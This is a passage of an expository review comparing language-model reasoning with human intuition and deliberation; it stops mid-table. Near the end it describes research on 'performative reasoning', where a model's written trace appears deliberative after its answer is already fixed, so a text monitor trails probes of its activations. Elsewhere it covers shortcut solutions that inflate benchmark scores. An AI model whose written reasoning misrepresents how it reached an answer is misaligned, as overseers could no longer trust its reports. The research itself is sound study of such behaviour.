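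Hagendorff and colleagues compare this to the well-developed intuition a person gets from seeing similar problems. It could also be a rule that works only for one type of item. When they showed GPT-3-davinci-003 solved examples first, its accuracy rose from 12% to 92% on lily pad items after seven examples, and from 2% to 92% on machine items after two. But a model can get every lily pad item right by subtracting one from the total time, and every machine item right by repeating the time in the question. The lily pad rule would fail if someone asked when the patch covered a quarter of the lake. Two of the small early models got 15% of the items right, almost all of them machine items, apparently because the models tended to repeat whichever number occurred most often.

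*Human-Like Intuitive Behavior and Reasoning Biases Emerged in Language Models* (Hagendorff and Fabi, 2023), an earlier version of the study, shows how one shortcut can produce both right and wrong answers. In one item, a rice cooker and a food processor cost $200 together, and the processor costs $40 more than the cooker. The cooker costs $80, but GPT-3-davinci-003 answered $160, the result of subtracting $40 from $200. When Hagendorff and Fabi removed the "more than" phrase from such items, so that simple subtraction was correct, the model got all of them right. It got 86% of the machine items right when one of the three numbers was changed, and 98% of the lily pad items right when the doubling was left out. A tester who used only the easy versions would have concluded that the model could solve the original problems.

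*(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models* tested several models on tasks from the psychology of reasoning and found that most of their wrong answers were not the ones that human biases produce. GPT-3.5 made human-like errors most often, in 21.7% of cases. A model can fail a lure item because it misreads the question or miscalculates, and such a failure is not evidence of anything like human intuition.

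### Believable conclusions and confidence

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) tests whether belief interferes with logic in language models as it does in people. In one example, the premises are that all students read and that some people who read also write essays. It does not follow that some students write essays, since the readers who write essays may not be students, but people often accept the conclusion. If the second premise is instead that some people who read are professors, people are much less likely to accept that some students are professors, although the logic is identical.

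Lampinen and colleagues wrote new problems of this kind and gave them to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. People and all of the models did better when belief and logic agreed. As in the experiments by Evans and colleagues in the 1980s, this was mainly because they accepted believable conclusions whether or not these followed from the premises. The models differed in how much logical validity also affected their answers, and two of them judged conclusions mostly by believability.

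Lampinen and colleagues also found that the models were less confident on problems that took people longer. They measured confidence as the difference in log probability between a model's two most likely answers. The relationship held after they controlled for belief, logic and whether the answer was correct, both for the problems above and for easier ones that began with phrases like "If puddles are bigger than seas". It did not hold for the Wason selection task, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule.

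This suggests that some of the same problems are difficult for models and people. But the link was weak (the reported statistics correspond to partial correlations of roughly −.1), and it does not mean that the models' processing took longer on those problems. Lampinen and colleagues scored the models' probabilities for fixed answers, and two answers can have similar probabilities without any extra processing.

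Lampinen and colleagues propose a possible alternative to two systems: one network that reasons well in some contexts and follows belief in others. On the easier problems, one model, Chinchilla, went from strong bias to nearly perfect scores when given a few solved examples. The team suggests that such a network may have learned some way to choose between a believable answer and a logical one, but leaves the search for the mechanism to others.

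Newer models mostly solve the Wason task. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on it in English, Hebrew and Russian. The models were much more accurate than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But they made systematic errors on questions about how common certain words are, which test whether someone relies on how easily examples come to mind.

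### Familiar puzzles with a change

The models of 2023 already did well on new versions of old lure items, so later researchers changed the correct answers. *PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) collected well-known riddles and logic puzzles and altered their conditions, often so much that the solution became trivial. The best of the 11 models tested were nearly perfect on the originals but did much worse on the altered versions. Many of the errors came from recalling the familiar puzzle, and others from making a simple question complicated. Telling models to think in a structured way helped but did not close the gap.

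Another test began on social media. According to *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026), a user asked four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away to wash a car. All four recommended walking, which would leave the car at home. This is a lure item because the heuristic of walking short distances is usually sensible and the exception is unstated.

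*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measured how strongly seven models preferred each answer when they had to give it immediately. The measure was

*s* = ln *P*(walk) − ln *P*(drive),

which is positive if the model favors walking. Six of the models favored it on all six wordings of the question. Their average scores ranged from 2.2, or odds of about 9 to 1, to 13.8, or about a million to one. The exception, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged −2.4, which is odds of about 11 to 1 for driving.

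The researchers then varied the distance and compared the car wash with a coffee shop, where walking makes sense. In both cases, the preference for walking fell as the distance grew, along curves of the same shape, but the car wash curve was lower by 2.0 to 10.1, depending on the model. If a model had applied the rule that the car must be at the car wash, distance should have made no difference. The purpose of the trip seems to have counted as one more reason to drive, which a short enough distance could outweigh. Even the one model that was right at 100 meters may not have applied the rule, since its curve had the same shape as the others.

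More text did not always help. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (2026) includes replies in which Gemini and DeepSeek recommended walking and then listed several reasons. The reasons justified an answer already given, as when a person spends time defending "10 cents". In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a short prompt that prescribed a structured way of reasoning led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recommend driving in all 100 attempts. When the same instructions were placed inside two longer prompts of the kind companies use in their products, the model recommended driving in 0 of 20 attempts with one and 6 of 20 with the other.

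In those last 20 attempts, seven replies mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, but only two of these recommended driving. Four other replies correctly recommended driving without mentioning it. It seems that the model did not need to state the decisive fact to answer correctly, and did not always use the fact when it did state it. However, the researchers identified both the mentions and the recommendations by searching for set phrases, which may have missed some wordings.

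The question was widely shared in early 2026, so later models may have been trained on text about it. If a newer model answers correctly, a tester still has to change the errand to find out whether the model has learned more than the answer to this one question.

### Right answers on hard benchmarks

Altered puzzles show that models can fail on easy questions, but their scores on hard ones are now very high. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts found mistakes in the materials and grading of all six physics benchmarks they checked, which had made models look worse than they were. On every corrected set, GPT-5.6-Sol solved more than 90% of the problems at least once in four attempts. The researchers note that the average over the four attempts better measures reliability.

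*Right Answer, Wrong Method* (Ren, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) argues that scores can also make models look better than they are. The researchers looked for correct solutions that replaced the essential step with a shortcut, such as guessing a formula from memory or generalizing from a few cases. Unusual but valid methods did not count. Such shortcuts occurred in 2.2% of solutions to common problems, 28.3% for Mathematical Olympiad-level problems, and 37.4% for Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions from many subjects.

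Leaving out correct answers that relied on shortcuts can change which model scores higher. On a set of hard science problems, GPT-5.5 got 48.1% right and Kimi-K3 got 46.9%. But 21% of GPT-5.5's correct answers relied on shortcuts, compared with 11% of Kimi-K3's. Without those answers, GPT-5.5 scores 38.0% and Kimi-K3 scores 41.7%.

One of Ren and colleagues' examples shows how hard it is to define a shortcut. A problem gives a 32-digit number and asks which six consecutive primes multiply to it. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until it found six with the right product. They count this as a shortcut because it avoids the number theory that the problem was meant to test. But a whole number has only one set of prime factors, so the matching product proves that the answer is correct, and the same search would work for any product of six consecutive primes.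 The search bypasses the intended skill, but it is not a heuristic in the sense of a method that fails on some items.

The percentages are also uncertain because other language models did most of the judging. These automatic judges agreed with expert labels on 75% of 300 solutions. The experts found shortcuts in 35% of the solutions, so a judge that approved everything would have agreed with them on 65%. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judges missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts found. But their numbers imply that the experts considered about a third of the flagged solutions sound, so the two kinds of error nearly cancel out.

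Better evidence comes from discouraging shortcuts. When Ren and colleagues told a model to avoid them and to abstain if it could not derive the answer, its accuracy on hard mathematics problems fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, and it declined to answer 27.3% of the problems. Correct answers reached without a shortcut fell less, from 41.2% to 35.2%. More than half of the lost accuracy had therefore come from shortcuts, but the instruction also reduced the number of correct answers the model reached without them.

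### How a network subtracts

In all of these tests, researchers infer the method from the answers or the written solution. For simple arithmetic, they can look at the network itself. Nikankin and colleagues studied how Llama3-8B and three other models complete prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Llama3-8B treats each whole number up to 1,000 as one token, so it has to produce 158 in a single forward pass.

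They first searched for the parts of the network that matter by running the model on one problem, replacing one part's activations with those from a different problem, and checking how much the answer changed. Early in the network, a few parts copied information about the numbers to the position of the equals sign. From the 16th of 32 layers onward, the answer could be read at that position. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to produce it.

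Most of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and made every number in that range slightly more likely. Suppose another favors numbers between 140 and 160, and a third favors numbers that end in 8. Each favors many wrong answers, but 158 is the only number that all three favor. Nikankin and colleagues call the collection a "bag of heuristics". Their software matched 91% of the most important neurons to a recognizable pattern.

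They then switched off all the neurons of one type. Accuracy on problems that fit the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. The model still solved many of the problems that fit because neurons with other patterns also supported the right answer. Switching off neurons of several types that applied to the same problem reduced accuracy much more than switching off the same number of neurons that didn't apply. Neurons with these patterns therefore help to cause the answer, rather than just accompanying it.

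Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use neither a table of memorized sums nor a robust algorithm. When the models' method fails, the usual reason seems to be that the relevant neurons give the right answer too little support. But the line between a bag of heuristics and a general procedure is not sharp. The method taught in school also relies on memorized facts, such as 6 + 9 = 15, and it is general because its few rules for combining them cover every case.

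The way Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, by combining a rough estimate with an exact last digit, is somewhere in between. Lindsey and colleagues found that the part of the network that handles a 6 plus a 9 was also active in text unrelated to arithmetic exercises. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it helped predict the year 1995, apparently because the volumes count up from a year that ends in 9. A memorized answer to 36 + 59 would not help there, so even a small, automatic piece of a calculation can be quite general.

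Both studies examined models from 2024 or earlier. Nikankin and colleagues add that a model might work differently if it reads numbers one digit at a time, since the school method depends on separating the digits.

### Training and prompting for two styles

Some researchers create the contrast between fast and slow answers themselves. Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, wrote 2,000 questions, mostly with the help of GPT-4o, and gave each an intuitive and a deliberate answer. When the question is whether a fasting diet is effective, the intuitive answer cites celebrities who endorse it, while the deliberate one discusses scientific evidence and individual health. The deliberate answers were much longer at first, so the researchers adjusted both kinds to an average of 82 to 84 tokens. They then trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to prefer one kind or the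 other.

Models trained toward the deliberate style did better on arithmetic and on tasks with symbols, such as joining the last letters of several words, while those trained toward the intuitive style did better on commonsense questions and gave shorter answers. When Ziabari and colleagues mixed the two kinds of training answers in seven proportions, accuracy changed steadily from one extreme to the other.

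Gradually changing the mix of training data could produce a steady change in results even if each answer came from one of two distinct processes, so the steady change does not prove a continuum. The intuitive answers were confident and relied on popular biases, while the deliberate ones were cautious, so the models may have learned a tone along with a way of solving problems. Still, the study shows that more deliberate text is not always better, at least for small models.

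Yang, Gao and Wu (2026), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, instead compared the same model in two modes. In the fast mode, it had to answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. In the slow mode, it wrote out a long chain of thought first. They treat accuracy in the fast mode as a measure of knowledge, and the gain in the slow mode as a measure of reasoning:

reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = corrections − losses.

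Corrections are the share of all questions that the model got wrong in the fast mode but right in the slow one, and losses are the share that it got right in the fast mode but wrong in the slow one.

In the 2025 preprint, Yang and colleagues report results for 15 models on MMLU, a benchmark of questions from 57 subjects. Writing out its reasoning raised Phi 14B's score from 78.1% to 84.1%. The model corrected 10.2% of its answers and changed 4.2% from right to wrong. The much smaller Qwen 1.5B corrected 13.8% but changed 17.7% from right to wrong, so its score fell from 53.9% to 50.0%. Averaged over the models, scores rose 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but fell 1.4 in history and 3.0 in political science.

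This resembles the two-response method. By a similar calculation from the figures, about 88% of Phi 14B's correct answers in the slow mode were already correct in the fast mode, compared with about 60% for people on lure items. The comparison is loose because most MMLU questions don't have a tempting wrong answer. The slow prompt also didn't include the fast answer, so a "correction" may just mean that two separate attempts gave different results, sometimes by luck.

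The pattern across subjects makes sense if writing helps with multi-step problems. But calling fast accuracy "knowledge" assumes that a model answering immediately can do nothing but retrieve facts. The Dallas example and the studies of arithmetic show that a single forward pass can also combine facts and calculate. Fast accuracy therefore includes whatever reasoning fits into one pass, and a larger model may fit in more. The slow mode may also help a model recall facts as well as reason with them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their definitions are simplified. They also treat all written reasoning alike, whether the model wrote fifty tokens or five thousand.

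## The length of a model's written reasoning compared with human response time

The length of a reasoning trace is a language model's closest counterpart to a person's response time. If models write more on the problems that take people longer, some of the same things are presumably hard for both, but it is much less clear that people and models solve the problems in the same way.

### Seven tasks in seconds and tokens

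In *The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2025) gave people and reasoning models the same problems. They timed the people to the millisecond and counted the tokens in the models' reasoning traces. Timing the models would have made little sense because, according to MIT News' *The cost of thinking*, a model's speed depends more on the computer it runs on than on the problem.

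The seven tasks were sums written in digits, sums written in words, syllogisms, formal logic, relational reasoning (working out an order from a set of comparisons), intuitive judgments about short stories, and ARC puzzles. In an ARC puzzle, a person sees pairs of colored grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The main model was DeepSeek-R1, and five other models gave similar results.

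The researchers compared human response times with model token counts in two ways. Across problems within a task, average human time and token count correlated .57 on average. Across tasks, each task's average time and average token count correlated .97. Hu and Wang (2026) cite both figures in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*. Arithmetic took the least effort from both people and models, and the ARC puzzles took the most.

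The correlation of .97 across tasks is higher, but it rests on only seven points. Tasks differ in how much there is to read, how many steps they need and how long the answer is, and any of these differences could lengthen both the model's reasoning and the human response time. For example, filling in a grid takes a person longer than typing a sum, however they worked out the answer. The correlation of .57 within tasks is better evidence because the problems are more alike. At that level, the length of the model's reasoning accounts for about a third of the variation in human times. Correlations for individual tasks range from .34 to .89 (Davidson, 2025, *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*).

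### Three objections

*PNAS*, the journal that published the study, later printed three critical letters, each with a reply from de Varda and colleagues.

Vankov and colleagues objected that a correlation between reasoning length and human response time does not show that the reasoning tokens help the model reach an answer. They tested GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI whose reasoning effort can be set to low, medium or high. Changing the setting barely affected accuracy on five of six tasks. The model also wrote a long reasoning trace for "2 + 2 = ?". They concluded that the model may have learned how long solutions to a type of problem usually are, without adjusting its effort to the specific problem.

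De Varda and colleagues replied that traces are linked to accuracy and that their length follows the features that make a problem complex. Hu and Wang cite this reply and regard the trace for 2 + 2 as a floor effect. If so, it distorts trace length for the easiest sums but doesn't change the order of the harder ones.

Yueqing Hu suggested that a trace may be "performative scaffolding", text that helps the model produce its next words without recording the computation behind them. Much of a trace may be unnecessary, which gives this idea some support. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) quotes the observation that a lot of the text can be removed. De Varda and colleagues answered that the length of a trace can predict human response times even if the trace is not a faithful record. People's spoken accounts of their thinking do not fully reveal it either.

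That reply is enough to defend the correlation. It gives less support for using token counts to measure effort, because a model could then write a long trace for reasons that have little to do with how much work the answer needed.

Dujmović argued that similar behavior does not show that two systems work the same way, giving the example of a bird and a car. Both take longer to travel farther, but this does not mean the car has wings. De Varda and colleagues accept the point. They say the similarity is at what cognitive scientists call the rational level, which concerns how a system should divide its effort among problems, and not at the algorithmic level, which concerns the steps it takes.

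After this exchange, the claim is that models divide tokens among problems roughly as people divide time, which is narrower than many readers might infer from the title.

### Changing the effort setting

Hu and Tianhong Wang then tested the correlation by giving all the tasks except the ARC puzzles to GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at each of the three effort settings. They reasoned that changing the setting might disturb the match with human times if that match were only a side effect of how wordy a model is.

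Reasoning traces were longer on the problems that took people longer, in every task and at every setting, with correlations from .24 to .91. The average correlation was about .51 at the low, medium and high settings.

However, the setting had hardly changed the length of the traces. On arithmetic, they were about as long at high effort as at low effort, and on the other tasks the differences were small. When trace lengths are nearly the same, their correlations with human times will be nearly the same too. Hu and Wang wrote that a stable correlation would be uninformative if the setting failed to change trace length. They then took the small change to mean that the setting limits how much a model can write, while training has already determined how the model divides its tokens among problems. This may be true, but testing it would take an intervention that makes the model write substantially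 more or less. The statistical tests were also inconclusive. They used only 12 pairs of correlations, and the data were only 2.4 times as likely if the setting had no effect as if it had one.

The same problem weakens the objection by Vankov and colleagues, who used one of the same models. If high effort adds few tokens, stable accuracy cannot show that extra tokens are useless. On another task, *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (Arthur, 2026) found that more effort did increase the share of correct answers on the hardest third of the items.

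Hu and Wang's arithmetic results are more informative. They compared easier and harder sums in four ways: addition versus subtraction, no carry versus a carry, two numbers versus three, and one-digit versus two-digit numbers. With two models and two formats (digits and words), this gave 16 comparisons at each effort setting. The harder sums had longer traces in all 16 comparisons at both low and medium effort, and in 15 at high effort. This is strong evidence that the models don't attach a trace of standard length to every sum, but it is weaker than 47 successes in 48 independent comparisons would be, because the three settings produced almost the same traces.

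People took reliably longer over a carry when the sum was in digits, but not when it was in words. GPT-OSS-120B showed the same pattern at all three settings, while the smaller model did not. Hu and Wang take this as a sign that trace length follows fine details of human difficulty, and more closely in larger models. But they tested only two models, and an effect that is reliable in only one format may not differ much between the two. Most of the arithmetic results also have a plain explanation. Adding a third number or carrying a 1 is an extra step, which takes a person more time and a model more words.

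### Explanations, offensive posts and invented words

In arithmetic and logic, a model could learn from the form of a problem roughly how long its solution should be. Arthur therefore turned to abductive reasoning, choosing the best explanation when the evidence doesn't settle the matter. In one item, Alec works at a renaissance fair, and later the performers have to pretend that something was part of the act. The two possible explanations are that Alec jumped up in front of everyone and that Alec's phone rang during a performance. The phone is the better explanation, but a model can't tell that, or how hard the item is, from the item's form.

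Arthur gave 160 of these items to 120 people and eight models. Longer items take longer to read, and item length alone correlated .67 with human response time. After Arthur controlled for length, the correlation between a model's token count and human response time ranged from .23 to .55 across the seven reasoning models. People and models also tended to fail on the same items. People were right 83% of the time on items that DeepSeek-R1 got right, compared with 48% on items it got wrong.

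DeepSeek-V3 is not a reasoning model, but it was prompted to write out steps. The length of its written reasoning had a correlation of .20 with human response times, compared with .33 for DeepSeek-R1, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the correlation may therefore come from writing out steps rather than from the training that reasoning models receive.

The length of a single reasoning trace is a noisy measure, like a single person's response time. Arthur ran GPT-OSS-20B 25 times on each item, sampling tokens partly at random, and averaged the lengths. The correlation with human response time rose from .41 to .55. It also rose for the other two models Arthur tested this way, though the gain for DeepSeek-R1 was too small to be reliable. Studies that use one trace per problem probably underestimate the correlation.

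In Davidson's study, 1,854 people each saw 15 pairs of invented social media posts and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Six reasoning models judged the same pairs. Davidson controlled the difficulty by varying the slurs. The choice is easy when one post contains a racist slur and the other has none. When both contain the same slur, or neither has one, a person has to consider something else, such as the topic or the replies. People took 31% longer on these harder pairs than on the easy ones, and the models' written reasoning was 51% to 306% longer.

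For single decisions, the correlation between human time and trace length was only .15 to .19. It rose as Davidson averaged over larger groups of similar pairs:

| Unit of comparison | Number of groups | Correlation, by model |
|---|---|---|
| Single pair | – | .15 to .19 |
| Same slurs, topics and user identities | 4,284 | .35 to .41 |
| Same slurs and topics | 420 | .74 to .80 |
| Same slurs | 28 | .85 to .93 |

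Averaging over random groups of the same size left the correlation at .14 to .19, so the increase depends on grouping pairs that are alike. Averaging within such groups cancels out chance differences, such as who was tired or read slowly. The high figures at the bottom apply to types of decision, much as the .97 from de Varda and colleagues applies to types of task. They give little indication of how long a particular person will take on a particular pair.

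Chen, Loca and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudowords as probes*, found no clear match between human response times and the token counts of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. In one experiment, participants saw a real Italian word, such as *alcolismo*, and chose which of two invented Italian words, *enfi* or *mavinchi*, was closer to it in meaning. A second experiment gave them one invented word and two real options. Each model was tested under two prompts, and the eight resulting correlations with human times ran from −.10 to .28. Only the highest was reliable, and one reliable result in eight tests is not surprising. But with only 50 items per experiment, a correlation has to be about .28 to count as reliable, so they could easily have missed a weak link.

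In this task people rely on how a word looks and sounds. Models may lack these cues because they receive text cut into tokens. One model's tokenizer splits the invented word *silargloipe* into *sil*, *arg*, *lo* and *ipe*, none of which suggests a meaning in Italian. A match in effort between people and models may require that the same information helps both, and here it probably did not.

Training also affects how closely trace length follows human response time. Developers often produce a small reasoning model by distillation, training it to imitate the traces of a larger one. Hu and Wang report that in an earlier study by Hu and colleagues, the average correlation between trace length and human times was .64 for the original models and .34 for their distilled copies. The copies still wrote long traces. The Decoder's *AI reasoning models think harder on easy problems than hard ones* reports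 that most of the ten models tested wrote more as tasks got harder, but the smallest, a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, wrote more on the easier language tasks.

Hu and Wang infer that the match comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out its own solutions and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. This would partly answer the worry that models merely imitate solutions of the right length, since distilled models, which are trained by imitation, match people less well. In *Performative Thinking?*, Palod, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) train networks from scratch on written derivations and also describe the link between length and difficulty as brittle. But distilled models are usually smaller too, which could contribute to their weaker match. Davidson recommends a cleaner test, training the same base model with and without reinforcement learning.

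### Successful and failed attempts at the same puzzle

All of these correlations compare averages across problems, so they can be high even if people and models behave in opposite ways on each problem. Suppose people average one minute on an easy puzzle and three on a hard one, while a model averages 2,000 tokens and 6,000. Both averages triple, so they match perfectly. But on the hard puzzle, people might take four minutes when they succeed and give up after two when they fail, while the model might write 4,000 tokens when it succeeds and 8,000 when it fails.

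Several studies have found that wrong answers come with longer traces. *Adaptive Look, Flexible Thought* (2026) reports that this generally holds on benchmarks that test reasoning about images, but not on those that mainly test perception. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what characters in a story believe, and found that errors clustered among extremely long responses, especially on the most complex of three benchmarks. However, hard questions tend to produce both long traces and wrong answers, so these results don't show that failed attempts at the same question are longer than successful ones. Researchers have to account for differences between questions first, as they do when they look for local dependence in people.

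Han-yu Wang (2026), in *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist*, did this with data that de Varda and colleagues had released. Wang distinguishes registering difficulty, which means spending more effort on harder problems, from allocating deliberation, which concerns when to continue and when to stop. The equation is

ln *T* = *α* + *β*₁*c* + *β*₂*cM* + *δ* + *γ* + *ε*.

*T* is the length of an attempt, in seconds for a person and in tokens for a model. *c* is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed, and *M* is 1 for a model and 0 for a person. *γ* is a separate constant for each item, much like time intensity in the hierarchical model of response times. *δ* accounts for overall differences in duration between agents, including the difference between seconds and tokens. *α* is a constant and *ε* is the residual. For people, *β*₁ is the difference in log duration between successful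 and failed attempts at the same item. For models, that difference is *β*₁ + *β*₂, so *β*₂ measures how far it departs from the difference for people.

On the ARC puzzles, *β*₂ was −0.66, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to −0.50. Since e^(−0.66) is about 0.52, the ratio of successful to failed duration was only about half as large for models as for people. Wang also analyzed the intuitive and relational tasks, but left out arithmetic because the models almost never failed. The table gives the difference between successful and failed attempts when Wang analyzed people and models separately, followed by *β*₂ from the joint analysis:

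| Task | People alone | Models alone | *β*₂ in joint analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC puzzles | +0.24 | −0.23 | −0.66 |
| Intuitive judgments | +0.10 | −0.33 | −0.41 |
| Relational reasoning | +0.42 | +0.31 | −0.97 |

On an ARC puzzle where failed human attempts last 100 seconds, successful ones would last about 127. If a failed model trace on that puzzle had 10,000 tokens, a successful one would have about 7,900. Across puzzles, though, traces were longer where people took longer, with rank correlations of .16 to .30. So trace length reflected some of the same differences in difficulty as human response time, even though models wrote more on a given puzzle when they failed.

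Relational reasoning is an exception. When Wang analyzes people and models separately, successful attempts are longer for both. The largest *β*₂ in the table appears only when Wang analyzes them together, and it is hard to interpret. The joint analysis gives each item a single constant for people and models, and the 20,052 human attempts largely determine it. If an item is hard only for models, long failed traces on it will look like an effect of failure. Each model also made only five to eight errors on this task.

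The ARC result has a milder version of the same problem. The separate analyses imply a gap of 0.48 between people and models, so about a quarter of the −0.66 seems to depend on giving both groups the same item constants, though the direction of the result does not.

A greater limitation is that the data contain only one attempt per model and puzzle. The model analysis therefore compares one model's success with another model's failure, and cannot show that DeepSeek-R1 writes more when it fails a puzzle than when it solves the same puzzle. The models also succeeded in only 247 of their 1,637 scored attempts at the ARC puzzles. The human data do not identify the participants, so people who rushed through the whole test and failed could have produced much of the human pattern, even if nobody gave up on a particular puzzle.

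People's recorded actions on the ARC puzzles give some support to the idea that effort made the difference. Some people who failed had stopped early, while others had worked hard. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 changes to the grid, and the slowest quarter had 79. When Wang accounted for the number of changes, the gap between successful and failed human attempts fell by about half.

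Failed traces also differed from successful ones of the same length. On the ARC puzzles, they had more expressions of doubt such as "wait" and "hmm", about one more per 2,300 characters. On relational reasoning, they were more repetitive.

Wang explains the difference with a rule for deciding when further thought is worth it. Let *V* be the expected value of giving the best answer currently available, and *κ* the cost of one more unit of thought. It makes sense to continue as long as

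expected increase in *V* − *κ* > 0.

A person who no longer sees a way forward expects little gain from continuing and stops. A model may keep writing because training led it to treat another step as promising, or because training rewarded features of long responses regardless of whether they helped. To find out whether the extra writing helps, Wang proposes randomly assigning different token limits to repeated runs of the same model on the same item. If accuracy rises with the limit, long failed traces may simply result from a policy that improves accuracy overall.

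People, like models, may persist when they can't solve a matrix puzzle, which would explain why people's slower answers are more often wrong. The contrast between people and models may therefore be less general than the title of Wang's study suggests. DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also wrote more when it was wrong on relational reasoning.

### Shorter traces on the hardest puzzles

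Models also sometimes stop early on hard problems. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2*ⁿ* − 1 moves, so three disks need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. The models wrote longer reasoning traces as the puzzles grew, but near the point where their accuracy collapsed, the traces became shorter, even though the models had tokens left.

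Critics questioned whether the collapse showed a failure of reasoning. In a reply titled *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen pointed out that the test required models to list every move, which takes more text than they can produce once there are enough disks. When asked instead to write a short program that prints the moves, models did much better. Some of the larger river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution.

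These are good reasons not to read the accuracy figures as a limit on what the models could work out. They explain the shorter traces less well, since traces shrank before the models ran out of tokens. A model may predict early on that the full list will be too long and stop trying to produce it, which would be sensible but also a form of giving up.

The Apple study and Wang's analysis could both be right, because they make different comparisons. Wang compared attempts at the same puzzle, while the Apple team compared puzzles of different sizes. A model could write less on puzzles that are far too hard for it and still, on any puzzle it has some chance of solving, write more when it fails than when it succeeds. Lyu and Bolt similarly assumed that people spend longest on items they have about an even chance of solving.

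If models' effort rises and then falls as problems get harder, the correlation between human times and trace lengths depends on the choice of problems. It will be strong for problems the models can solve. Adding problems that people can solve slowly but models cannot solve could weaken or reverse it.

The trace length for two problems combined can also differ from the sum of the lengths for each problem alone. A person takes about as long to solve two unrelated problems in a row as to solve them separately. According to The Decoder, when researchers combined pairs of mathematics problems into single questions, the effort of all ten models was far from what they expected. A correlation across single problems would not reveal this difference.

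### Short and long traces from one procedure

Davidson's study comes closest to the contrast between fluent and labored performance, although its task has no correct answers. People and models can choose quickly when the options differ greatly in offensiveness, but have to consider more when they don't. The models' trace lengths seemed to fall into two groups. A statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution for five of the six models, while human response times showed no sign of a second peak.

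The two peaks may reflect two kinds of processing, but Davidson notes that a single process could also produce them if some pairs are easy and others hard. For example, a model might always compare the posts on the most important feature first, stop if they differ clearly, and otherwise go on to the next feature. It would then write short traces when the slurs differ and long ones when they match. Summaries of Gemini 2.5 Pro's traces are consistent with this procedure. They mentioned the topic, the replies and the number of likes more often when the slurs were the same.

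The single peak in human response times is no better evidence for a single process. Response times include the time people take to read the posts and click on one. This time varies a great deal from person to person, which could blur two peaks into one.

People's and models' effort could therefore match closely whether both follow this one procedure, both switch between two kinds of processing, or people do one and models the other. On the tasks where it holds, the correlation does show that trace length is related to the difficulty people experience. It also helps testers find items to examine more closely. If people take a long time on a problem that a model answers correctly after a very short trace, the model may have recalled the answer, used a shortcut, or done the work in its activations without writing it down.

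## When a model settles on its answer during written reasoning

A long reasoning trace can be as misleading as a short one, because it makes a fluent success look labored if the model could have given the same answer before it wrote anything. Researchers check for this by looking for the model's answer partway through the trace.

### Three ways to find the answer early

Suppose a model has written a third of its trace on a question with options A to D, and will eventually answer B. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, used three methods to find out whether a model already favors its final answer at such a point:

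- **Probe:** a small classifier predicts the final answer from the model's activations so far.
- **Forced answer:** the researchers cut off the trace, add text that ends the reasoning and begins the answer, and record how likely the model is to write each letter next.
- **Text monitor:** a second language model reads the trace so far and predicts the final answer, or reports that the text doesn't yet point to one.

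If the probe and the forced answer give B well before the monitor does, the network already favors an answer that its text has not revealed. Boppana and colleagues call the text between those two points performative reasoning: it reads as deliberation, although the answer is already settled.

All three methods predict the model's final answer, whether or not it is correct, so an early match could indicate an early mistake instead of a fluent success.

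The probe had to combine activations from many tokens. One that used a single token's activations predicted the final answer only 32% of the time on the MMLU benchmark, barely better than guessing among four options. A probe that learned how much weight to give each earlier token reached 88%, averaged over all points in the trace. Such a probe might partly solve the question itself. Boppana and colleagues tested for this by training the same kind of probe on random answers, and it did no better than chance. This is a weak check, because no probe could learn to predict anything from random answers. Forced answers avoid the problem because they don't need a trained classifier.

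### Recall questions and harder science questions

Boppana and colleagues studied DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on two benchmarks. One was a corrected version of MMLU, where most questions mainly require recalling a fact. The other was GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics that more often require several steps of reasoning.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the start of the trace, and the monitor reached the same accuracy later. One question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe's confidence in option B was above 90% before DeepSeek-R1 had written any of its trace, and it stayed the same while the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

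On GPQA, all three methods began near chance for DeepSeek-R1 and improved together. To compare the benchmarks, Boppana and colleagues measured how fast each method's accuracy rose over the trace and took the difference between these slopes. For example, if the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while the monitor's rises from 10% to 90%, the slopes are .3 and .8 and the gap is .5. If both rise from 30% to 80%, the gap is zero. The published gaps were:

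| Model and benchmark | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
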